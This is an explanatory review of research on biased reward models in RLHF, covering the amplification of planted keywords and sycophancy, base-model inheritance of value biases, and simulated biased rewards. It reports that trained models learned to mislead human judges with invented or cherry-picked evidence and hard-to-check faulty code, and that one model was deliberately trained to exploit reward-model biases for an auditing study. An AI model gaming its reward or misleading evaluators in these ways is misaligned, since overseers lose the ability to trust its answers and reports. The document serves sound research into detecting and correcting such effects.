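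The reverse test combined a biased reward model with clean policies. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations and checked that the models' better answers did not tend to contain the keyword. They then trained reward models from these two models on the biased preference data and ran PPO. When response quality peaked during training, the share of responses mentioning AI had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. If this test used 500 prompts, as the main experiments did, the increase for Llama could be due to chance.

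A learned bias can therefore spread to a policy that did not have it, at least in the Qwen model. But these increases are much smaller than the rise to 100% in the original policy, so most of that rise probably came from the link between the keyword and quality in the policy's own responses. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used different language models.

### How strong must the correlation be?

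The original policy's two kinds of answers differed enormously in quality, so the researchers also trained policies with smaller differences. In the weak condition, a response with the keyword was only slightly better than one without it. In the published example, both responses suggest something risky and the one that mentions AI is a little less harmful. In the negligible condition, the two kinds of responses were about equally good:

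| Condition | Only the chosen response mentions AI | Only the rejected response mentions AI | Effect of best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | Rises from 11.0% to 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | No increase |

The negligible condition shows that the difference in quality causes the effect. The labels in the weak condition are still extremely one-sided because a preference label records which response is better but not by how much, so a slight advantage that a judge notices every time produces the same labels as a large one. Pairing the best of four responses with the worst also makes the labels more one-sided, because it leaves out most pairs that are close in quality.

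The effect extends beyond the word "AI". The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other biases: propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism; promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike; and statements in which the model sought to preserve itself, acquire resources or improve its own reasoning. Best-of-N made all nine more common. The word "AI" also became more common when the researchers took their prompts from three other datasets.

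A small share of biased pairs is enough to produce the effect. Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned AI into the original HH-RLHF data. When these pairs made up 5% of the dataset, best-of-N amplified the keyword about as much as it had with the fully biased data. The other 95% probably did little to correct the reward model because few ordinary pairs have one response that mentions AI and one that doesn't.

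### Why didn't sturdier reward models solve it?

Hahm and colleagues tried three methods that other researchers had designed to make reward models harder to exploit. InfoRM tries to discard information that is irrelevant to the raters' choices. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds artificial pairs in which the rejected response is an answer to some other prompt. The table gives the results of PPO with each. The win rate measures how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's response to the original policy's, with a tie counting as half a win:

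| Method | Matched pairs in which it favours the keyword | Highest share of responses mentioning AI | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | Above 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

InfoRM and RRM limited the keyword's share but lost most of the improvement in quality. In best-of-N, all three methods raised the keyword's share and the win rate by nearly the same amounts.

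The greeting example helps explain this. InfoRM does not discard the keyword, because the keyword does predict the labels. WARM averages several reward models, which removes the errors that differ between them, but all of its models were trained on the same one-sided pairs. Only RRM adds pairs in which the keyword can appear in the rejected response alone, because it marks unrelated answers as rejected, some of which mention AI. RRM had the weakest preference for the keyword, but even in its enlarged dataset the keyword appeared only in the chosen response in 10.32% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4.11%.

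Repeated rounds of RLHF led to a similar trade-off. In each new round, the researchers sampled responses from the best policy so far, added newly labelled pairs to the dataset, trained a new reward model, and restarted training from the original policy. The keyword spread about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much more slowly in the fifth. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

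By then, both responses mentioned AI in 64.52% of pairs, up from 3.12%, because the improved policies used the keyword almost everywhere. Such pairs teach the reward model about quality but neither reward nor penalise the keyword. The share of pairs in which only the rejected response mentioned AI fell from 0.12% to 0.04%.

The researchers also tried to detect the problem by sampling 512 responses to each prompt and checking whether they fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. This test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered policy and 2 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the actual trigger. But only 44% of the flagged prompts contained it, so the test is at best a first screen.

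### Does this happen without deliberate engineering?

Hahm and colleagues created the correlation on purpose, and they say it is an open question whether it occurs naturally. Their data were also unusually favourable to the effect, because a single policy wrote all the responses and the keyword almost never appeared in a worse answer. Public preference datasets often combine responses from many language models, so they should contain more pairs in which a given feature does not coincide with higher quality.

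Weaker correlations of this kind seem likely, for example between jargon and expertise. The researchers also cite Fulay and colleagues, who found that reward models trained to favour truthful statements can show political bias. To show that this happens in practice, someone would need to measure which unwanted attributes accompany an ordinary policy's better answers, then test whether a reward model trained on those answers favours the same attributes on matched pairs.

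### What does a reward model inherit from its language model?

In the greeting example, the starting weights remained after training because the data did not determine them. A real reward model starts with billions of weights from a language model, and preference data leave many of its scores undetermined. Two reward models trained on the same data from different starting weights could therefore differ in those scores.

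Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such differences in ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They compared the scores the models gave to many possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, had given their highest scores to different words. The Gemma-based model favoured variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model favoured variations of "Freedom".

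To test whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement) or communion (relationships with others). Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Across 27 versions that asked for the worst thing, these differences reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that simply gave certain words higher scores would favour them in both cases. The differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, so they are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

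The language models themselves showed the same split. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words. This held both for the versions tuned to follow instructions and for the earlier versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, which suggests the difference existed before anyone collected preferences.

### Separating the starting model from the preference data

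Public reward models usually differ in both their starting model and their training data, so comparing them can't show which one caused a difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own, one starting from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference pairs and training settings. They repeated this with two separate datasets and with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs.

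When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between them was widest at the start, then narrowed until about a third of the way through training, when it stopped shrinking. The choice of dataset had little effect on the gap, but the number of pairs mattered, and the gap became small only with roughly 100,000 or more. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the others remained even with the largest dataset.

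The training method may affect how much of the original language model's preferences survives. Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a technique designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which might also preserve its preferences. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Retraining the whole network might erase more of the original preferences, but they didn't test this.

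Both reward models learned from the same choices, so the raters can't be the source of the difference between them. The experiment doesn't show which reward model is biased, because the researchers did not ask the raters whether love is greater than freedom, and ordinary preference data contain few comparisons that would answer the question. If the raters have a definite preference, at most one of two reward models with opposite preferences can match it.

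A starting model can also affect which language model's responses a reward model favours. Malik and colleagues tested this while developing RewardBench 2. They had trained 120 reward models, many of them starting from Llama, Qwen, or Tulu (which the Allen Institute for AI developed from Llama). Eight language models answered 977 prompts, and each reward model ranked the eight answers to every prompt.

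Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models ranked answers from their own starting model, or from its close relatives, slightly but significantly higher than other reward models did. A high rank alone would prove little, since some language models write better answers, but quality can't explain why reward models rank the same answers differently.

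They then separated the reward models by training data. Those trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork's data did, which makes sense because Tulu had written some of the responses in its dataset. But among reward models trained on the same dataset, the starting model still made a difference. Inheritance from the starting model may also account for some of the sensitivity to writing style that Fein and colleagues found.

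The same experiments suggest that reward models inherit abilities as well as tastes. These are the best results for two starting models after training on the Tulu and Skywork data combined:

| Starting model | Average | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 73.3% | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.8% | 61.7% | 89.6% |

The averages are almost equal, but the Qwen-based model is about 10 points better at maths and the Llama-based one about 10 points better at safety. Each row reports the best of several training runs, so small differences could be luck, but these are large. Such differences could also affect which biases a reward model acquires, because a model that judges mathematical reasoning poorly has more to gain from using superficial signs of a correct answer. Nobody appears to have tested whether reward models rely on these signs most in the subjects where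 their starting models are weakest.

Leading reward models may share inherited preferences because many of them are built on the same family of base models. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models, although replacing Llama with the best alternative of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%. When several of these reward models score the same response higher, the shared preference may come partly from Llama rather than from the people whose preferences they were trained on.

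## How does optimising against a reward model amplify its biases?

A reward model's biases affect users only when developers train a policy against its scores or use the scores to choose between responses. Shapira and colleagues work out how much more common an attribute of responses becomes in each case. They apply the results mainly to sycophancy, using prompts where the user states a false belief, but the mathematics holds for any attribute.

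### The optimal policy reweights the base policy

The standard objective is the average reward of a policy π minus 1/β times its KL divergence from the base policy π₀. Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. At the optimum no such move can raise the objective, so extra probability must be worth the same on every response. For a response y, that worth is r(y) − (1/β) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)), apart from a constant. Setting it to the same value for all responses and solving for π(y) gives:

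π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here exp(β × r) means e to the power β × r, and Z is its average over the base policy's responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The optimal policy is therefore the base policy with every response reweighted according to its score. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 5. A response that the base policy never produces keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, so this kind of optimisation can't create new behaviours.

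The formula describes an ideal endpoint. Algorithms such as PPO approximate it if they run for long enough and the policy is flexible enough.

### How much more common does an attribute become?

Let g be 1 for a response that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't. Theorem 1 states that:

change in the attribute's frequency = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the covariance is over the base policy's responses, and it is positive when responses with the attribute have larger weights, on average, than those without it. The right-hand side depends only on the base policy and the reward model, so a developer could in principle calculate the change before training.

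For a yes-or-no attribute, the theorem is easier to use in terms of odds. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × r) among the base policy's responses with the attribute, and m₀ the average among those without it. Then:

odds after training = odds before training × m₁ / m₀

Suppose that 30% of the base policy's responses agree with a user's mistake and the rest correct it. Suppose also that the rewards for agreeing have the same distribution as the rewards for correcting, but shifted up by 0.405, the gap that a uniform 60% preference among raters would produce. The ratio m₁ / m₀ is then exp(0.405 × β), or about 1.5 at β = 1. This raises the odds of agreement from 30:70 to 45:70, and its frequency from 30% to 39%. At β = 5 the ratio is about 7.6, and the frequency reaches 76%.

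The same gap has very different effects at other base rates:

| β | Starting from 1% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 39% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 49% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 76% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 37% | 96% | 99.9% |

The raters in this example preferred agreement in only 60% of comparisons, yet the policy agrees 96% of the time at β = 10. The policy is trained to earn a high average reward, not to reproduce the raters' proportions, so a response with a slightly higher score is worth choosing every time once the KL penalty is weak enough.

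Restarting training from the tuned policy has the same effect as raising β. If developers train at β = 1, then use the result as the new base policy and train again at β = 1 on the same reward, the two reweightings multiply and give the optimum for β = 2. Five such rounds would raise agreement from 30% to 76%, even though each policy would stay close to the one before it.

The formula depends on the reward gap, not on bias strength, which is the effect of the attribute alone. An attribute can therefore spread because the policy's better answers happen to contain it, as the keyword "AI" did in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. An attribute that the reward model favours can also fail to spread if it usually comes with worse answers.

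### Weak optimisation depends on average rewards

When β is small, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and Theorem 1 simplifies to:

change ≈ β × Cov(g, r) = β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the attribute's frequency under the base policy. In the 30% example, β = 0.1 gives a rise of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.405, or 0.85 percentage points. The approximation fails when β is large enough. At β = 10, it gives an impossible frequency of 115%.

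It is useful because it needs only average rewards, which the analysis of raters' preferences can supply. Theorem 2 turns it into a guarantee that if the covariance between attribute and reward is positive on average across prompts, the attribute becomes more common for every β up to some limit. The theorem doesn't establish how high that limit is.

The average gap across prompts can have the opposite sign to the overall effect of weak optimisation, because each prompt's gap is weighted by p × (1 − p), where p is how often the policy agrees. Suppose the policy agrees 1% of the time on one prompt, where agreement scores 1 point higher, and half the time on another, where agreement scores 0.2 points lower. The average gap is +0.4, but the covariances are about +0.01 and −0.05, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy overall. An audit that scores equal numbers of agreeing and correcting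 responses can measure the gap on each prompt, but predicting the overall effect also requires knowing how often the policy agrees on each one.

### Rare high scores can reverse the direction

Strong optimisation can move a policy in the opposite direction from weak optimisation on the same reward. Optimisation weights each response by exp(β × r), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of optimisation. When β is large, the weight grows so quickly with the score that a few responses with exceptionally high scores affect the policy more than the average score does.

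Suppose that every correction scores 1. Most agreeing responses score 0, but one in ten is a fluent, well-argued defence of the user's mistake, and it scores 3. Agreeing responses average 0.3, so the reward gap is −0.7 and the reward model appears to discourage sycophancy. Starting from a base rate of 30%, the optimal policy behaves like this:

| β | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
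| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 71% |

At β = 2, a response that scores 1 gets a weight of about 7, and one that scores 3 gets a weight of about 403. The persuasive defences make up 3% of the base policy's responses but 69% of the optimal policy's.

Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which the exceptional responses lack the attribute, so weak optimisation increases it and strong optimisation removes it. The reversal in the table is more dangerous for an auditor, because the reward model would pass a check of average rewards. A small sample might not contain any of the responses that decide the outcome. If persuasive defences made up 1% of agreeing responses, an auditor who scored 64 agreeing responses would have about a 53% chance of seeing none.

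### Best-of-N depends on rank

Best-of-N sampling selects the highest-scoring of N responses, so only the order of the scores matters. In the extreme case, every response with an attribute that the reward model is biased towards outscores every response without it, so the selected response lacks the attribute only if all N samples do. If samples are independent and each has a 30% chance of having the attribute, the selected response has it with probability 1 − 0.7ᴺ, which is 51% for N = 2, 76% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8.

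In this case, it makes no difference whether the attribute adds 0.405 points or 40. The effect of best-of-4 depends on how the gap compares with other variation in the reward. If rewards in each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the attribute shifted them by 0.405, best-of-4 would raise the attribute's frequency only from 30% to about 34%. The frequency at the KL-regularised optimum with β = 5 would still be 76%, because a uniform shift multiplies the odds by the same factor however widely the rewards vary.

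Theorem 3 covers every case between these extremes:

change in the attribute's frequency = N × Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹)

U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a response with U = 0.9, the probability that three other independent samples all score no higher is 0.9³, or 73%; for one with U = 0.5, it is 12.5%. Best-of-4 therefore makes the first response about 2.9 times as likely as it was under the base policy and halves the probability of the second. As N grows, selection concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, so rare high scores can reverse the direction here too.

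This formula describes the actual procedure, unlike the formula for training. It assumes only that the samples are independent and that no two tie for the highest score.

### Does the reward gap predict what happens?

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues returned to the factual questions on which they had measured reward gaps. Roughly 30–40% of prompts had a positive gap, and this share was similar for all three public reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user only suggested a wrong one.

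The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap, then applied best-of-N to a different language model, based on Llama 3, with no instruction to agree or disagree. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap.

Part of this result follows from the setup, because the same reward model defined the two groups and selected the responses. But the gap was measured on responses that other models had been instructed to write, and those might have scored differently from spontaneous ones. Average rewards might also have been a poor predictor of the highest scores, which determine what best-of-N selects. Neither problem was large enough to make the prediction fail.

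Style may explain some of the gaps. Responses written under the instruction to support the user may have been more assertive or encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. If the reward model scored these responses higher for their style, best-of-N could still select more agreement on those prompts, but the underlying bias would be towards confidence rather than agreement.

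A version of the same Llama model fully trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version before PPO, but this result is harder to interpret. It is consistent with the theory, but a positive gap on a minority of prompts doesn't by itself predict an overall rise in sycophancy. The policy may have been most evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, or the PPO run may have used a reward that favoured agreement more often than the three reward models in the audit did.

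### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

If a reward gap drives amplification, subtracting points from agreeing responses should stop it. Too small a penalty leaves some amplification, and too large a one pushes the policy to contradict users more than it did before training. Theorem 6 gives the exact penalty λ for a prompt on which the user holds a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

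In the constant-gap example, λ is 0.405 for every β. In the example with rare persuasive defences, no penalty is needed at β = 0.5, but at β = 2 the penalty must be 0.86. A developer who increases the optimisation strength may therefore have to recalculate a penalty that used to work.

If uncorrected training would increase agreement, this penalty keeps it at exactly the base policy's rate. Otherwise, the penalty is zero. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the result is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one that uncorrected training would have produced. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among corrections or among agreeing responses, so the policy keeps what else it learned about writing each kind well. It also keeps any sycophancy that the base policy already had.

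Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues show that a single penalty can keep average agreement across prompts at its original level, though agreement may rise on some prompts and fall on others. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their own minimal penalty in training.

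The correction needs a detector that identifies when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it. Endorsement can be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the evidence on the user's side. Suppose the detector always misses one-fifth of the agreeing responses in the constant-gap example. At β = 5, the penalty cancels the advantage of the detected responses, but the undetected ones keep their full advantage. Agreement rises from 30% to about 50%, compared with 76% without any penalty, and about two-thirds of the agreeing responses are now ones the detector misses.

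### When does amplification not happen?

An attribute can't become more common if both the reward gap and the rare high scores favour responses without it. Even when the gap favours the attribute, the rise is small if the base policy almost never shows it or almost always does. The factor p × (1 − p), where p is the base rate, is 0.21 at 30% but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. For example, a policy that reliably names Canberra as Australia's capital assigns little probability to agreeing with a user who suggests Sydney, so a modest reward for agreement has little effect.

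If a base policy already uses lists in 99% of its answers, training can raise that frequency by at most one percentage point, even if the reward model prefers lists. A developer who sees no change during training therefore can't conclude that the reward is unbiased.

A small base rate delays amplification but doesn't prevent it. With a constant gap of 0.405, the attribute reaches 50% at β = 2.1 if it starts at 30%, at β = 11 if it starts at 1%, and at β = 34 if it starts at one in a million. Each tenfold drop in a small base rate adds only about 5.7 to the required β. Some training runs use far higher values, and a run with no KL penalty has no finite β.

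Real training amplifies rare attributes less than the ideal formula suggests, because an algorithm can reinforce only the responses it samples. A policy that shows an attribute once in a million responses will probably not show it at all in a run of 100,000. Even when rare responses appear, they have little influence on the average update. Suppose a policy's only adjustable number is the log-odds of the attribute, and plain gradient ascent on the average reward changes it in small steps. Reaching 50% then takes about 30 times as many steps from a base rate of 1% as from 30%, and about 280 times as many from 0.1%.

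The advantage of a common behaviour therefore grows as training reinforces it. The research group Geodesic describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how a model's starting behaviour affects how reinforcement learning changes it. Making an unwanted attribute rare before training starts may help more than the optimal-policy formula implies.

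### Training for approval without better answers

The formulas describe changes in one attribute at a time, but optimisation acts on every attribute at once. If human approval rises with the reward but correctness doesn't, training will make people approve of the answers more often without making the answers more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this in full PPO runs on two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in separate runs against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other a general model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a coding model wrote programs, and a simple rule rewarded those that passed the two easiest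 tests available. The researchers chose this rule because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then recruited people to judge 250 questions per task, with answers from before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the runs. The table shows what happened to the human judgements, with changes in percentage points:

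| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after | Change in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | +24.1 |
| Question-answering, general | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | +23.5 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | +18.3 |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the question-answering model was more likely to invent or cherry-pick evidence for its choice. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

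The judges had little chance of catching these faults. They had three minutes per question, and each passage was about 5,000 tokens long, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read. Before the model was trained, their error rate was already above 40%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. After it was trained against the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing. They might have resisted the arguments better with more time, but raters who supply preference data also work under time pressure.

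In the terms of Theorem 1, the rewards for the base policy's outputs apparently covaried positively with approval and hardly at all with correctness. Wen and colleagues did not measure these covariances, so their experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not test the formula. Human ratings after training were a weak check, as in OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o, because the judges had the same weaknesses as the reward.

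A performance score can hide the same kind of change. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in four controlled environments where language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence in an answer or copying text to score better on automatic metrics. Some shortcuts became more common while the model's ordinary score stayed level or improved, and some became harder to remove once learned.

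### Which traits spread during training?

Theorem 1 has a close relative in evolutionary biology. The Price equation, which *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) uses to study populations, relates the change in a trait's average value to the fitness of the individuals that have it:

average fitness × change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) + average of (fitness × change in the trait between parent and offspring)

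If we define a response's fitness as exp(β × r), then average fitness is Z, and Theorem 1 is the Price equation without its last term. That term is zero because reweighting changes how common a response is but not its content.

An update that makes a neural network more likely to give one flattering answer also changes the probabilities of its other answers, including answers to prompts that never appeared in training. The optimal-policy formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict how far behaviour learned on one kind of prompt will spread to others.

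Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it in several training pipelines.

In reward-seeking, a model works out what will earn a high score and does that. *Physics of RL*, a toy model, compares this with behaviours that earn a high score without such reasoning. It suggests that enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare, and that the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it takes. This is probably because a habit suited to one task is reinforced only when that task comes up, while a general strategy can be reinforced on all of them.

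The same reasoning may apply to a reward model's biases, although the toy model is not specifically about them. If a reward model favours bold text on every kind of prompt, each batch of training data reinforces that preference, but most batches would not reinforce a preference for jargon that applies only to legal answers. The broader bias could therefore spread much faster, even if both are equally strong on the prompts where they apply. It would also be more likely to carry over to prompts outside the training set.

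## How are biased reward models simulated?

Nobody has a complete list of the biases in a real reward model, so auditors who find six can't tell how many they missed. When a policy's answers get worse during training, several faults in the reward could be responsible, and researchers may not know about all of them.

Researchers study training signals whose faults they know. Some introduce the fault themselves. For example, Hahm and colleagues engineered a policy whose better answers mentioned "AI", and others add a fixed bonus to certain scores to test a search method. Other researchers define the true standard and measure how far a reward model departs from it.

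### One reward model as the standard for another

Human labels are expensive, and measuring small effects requires many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

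They then optimised policies against the proxies. Since the gold score was the true standard by definition, they could score every response with both models and see when a higher proxy score stopped bringing a real improvement. With both best-of-N and PPO, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fit the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then:

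best-of-N: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-N reaches this at about N = 1,400. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

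Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same data didn't help, but four times as much data did. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The eventual fall in the gold score is evidence about the kind of errors the proxies make. Suppose a proxy's score were the gold score plus unrelated random noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Selecting for a high proxy score would then partly select for noise, so each extra point of proxy score would bring only half a point of gold score, but the gold score would never fall. The fall means either that the noise didn't fit these assumptions or that the proxies made systematic errors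 on the responses they scored highest.

The formulas measure how much harm these errors cause but don't identify which attributes earn undeserved reward. The design also treats the gold model's biases as correct, so if the gold model and the proxy both overvalue long answers, the experiment records no error.

### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one using newer models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers increased N in best-of-N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score.

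This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and another 500-fold increase in data would add about three-quarters of that rise. The pattern persisted when the researchers reversed a third of the labels as noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

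Limited data can explain this slow growth without biases. In the researchers' theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent random draws, so comparisons carry no information about responses outside the dataset. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the highest of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log n). A good fit to this curve therefore isn't evidence that the proxy consistently overvalues some attribute.

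The theory also suggests that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested this with human preferences or by training a policy, but they cite Rafailov and colleagues, who found the same rise and fall with methods such as DPO.

### Training on a known share of misleading examples

In a gold-model experiment, the proxy's errors arise during training and the researchers don't choose them. To study a particular error, they can add its cause to the training data.

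In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted nine misleading patterns, each in either 10% or 90% of a set of training examples. Some patterns put something irrelevant, such as a date, in the correct answer but not in the wrong one. Others limited correct answers to an unusually narrow range, such as 1 to 5 for maths problems.

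The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on each set using three methods: DPO, KTO (another preference-based method), and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the correct answers. This produced 162 models. They then measured accuracy on a wider range of questions.

More contamination did not always lower accuracy:

- **Questions about a document:** Accuracy fell sharply when the misleading examples always preferred "no answer". On some of the other patterns, supervised fine-tuning scored about 40–48%, compared with 30–34% for DPO and KTO.
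- **Maths:** DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning, and accuracy often stayed level or rose slightly as contamination increased.
- **Instructions with constraints:** Accuracy usually fell when the misleading examples used a three-word vocabulary. On the other two patterns it was very low throughout, so those results reveal little.

The researchers measured accuracy, not how often the misleading pattern appeared in the answers, so the stable maths results don't prove that the models ignored it. A model could include a needless word in every solution and still get full marks. The narrow range of answers may also have been fairly harmless. In one example, the researchers narrowed the range by telling the model to divide its result by 20, so it still had to solve the original problem.

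Shuieh and colleagues' study has no uncontaminated condition for comparison. Its 10% condition may already include some of the damage, because 5% biased pairs produced nearly the full effect in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. Since Shuieh and colleagues trained policies directly, their results can't show what a separate reward model would learn from the same data.

### A simulated reward model with invented biases

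In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues simulated a reward model with 52 invented biases, including preferences for chocolate in recipes, for an unconventional way of naming variables in Python code, and for giving a country's population whenever the response mentions the country. They then trained a policy to exploit most of these biases and asked teams of auditors to work out what was wrong with it.

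The policy first had to learn about the biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents, such as news articles, company memos and paper abstracts, about a fictional Oxford study that had found all 52 biases in reward models across the industry. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. In a multiple-choice test of their contents, the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model.

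The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. The held-out biases included a preference for colour words in Spanish responses and for ending a poem with an extra rhyme about the poem itself. They first used supervised fine-tuning, on examples from which they had tried to remove every case where a held-out bias could apply, and then reinforcement learning.

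During reinforcement learning, Claude 3.6 Sonnet simulated the reward model by checking each response against a list of the 47 biases. A response received a bonus for each bias it exploited, and the first bonus was larger than later ones.

The simulated reward did not account for response quality. The researchers left out a real reward model because real ones penalised responses that exploited the invented biases. Without a reward for quality, responses became increasingly incoherent as training continued, so the researchers stopped after 100 steps. The simulation isolates the effect of the biases, but it can't show how they would interact with a reward for good answers, as they do in ordinary RLHF.

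### Did unrewarded biases spread too?

The researchers measured how often the model exploited each bias when it had an opportunity, such as including chocolate when it wrote a recipe. These are the averages after each stage, with margins of 2 to 4 percentage points:

| Stage | 47 rewarded biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the synthetic documents | 21% | 20% |
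| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some of these behaviours are normal. Reading about the biases had little effect by itself, but once the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of them, it also exploited the other five much more often.

The documents seem to be the main reason. When the researchers repeated the training without them, the model's final rate on the held-out biases was only 20%. With the documents, the model apparently learned to do whatever they described reward models as favouring, as well as the specific behaviours that earned a bonus.

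The model might also have learned the held-out biases from the supervised examples, since the researchers found that a few contained them despite the filtering. The researchers therefore trained another version with reinforcement learning alone, and the held-out biases still became more common. Even in that version, a response could earn a bonus for a rewarded bias while also showing a held-out one, so training might have reinforced the two together.

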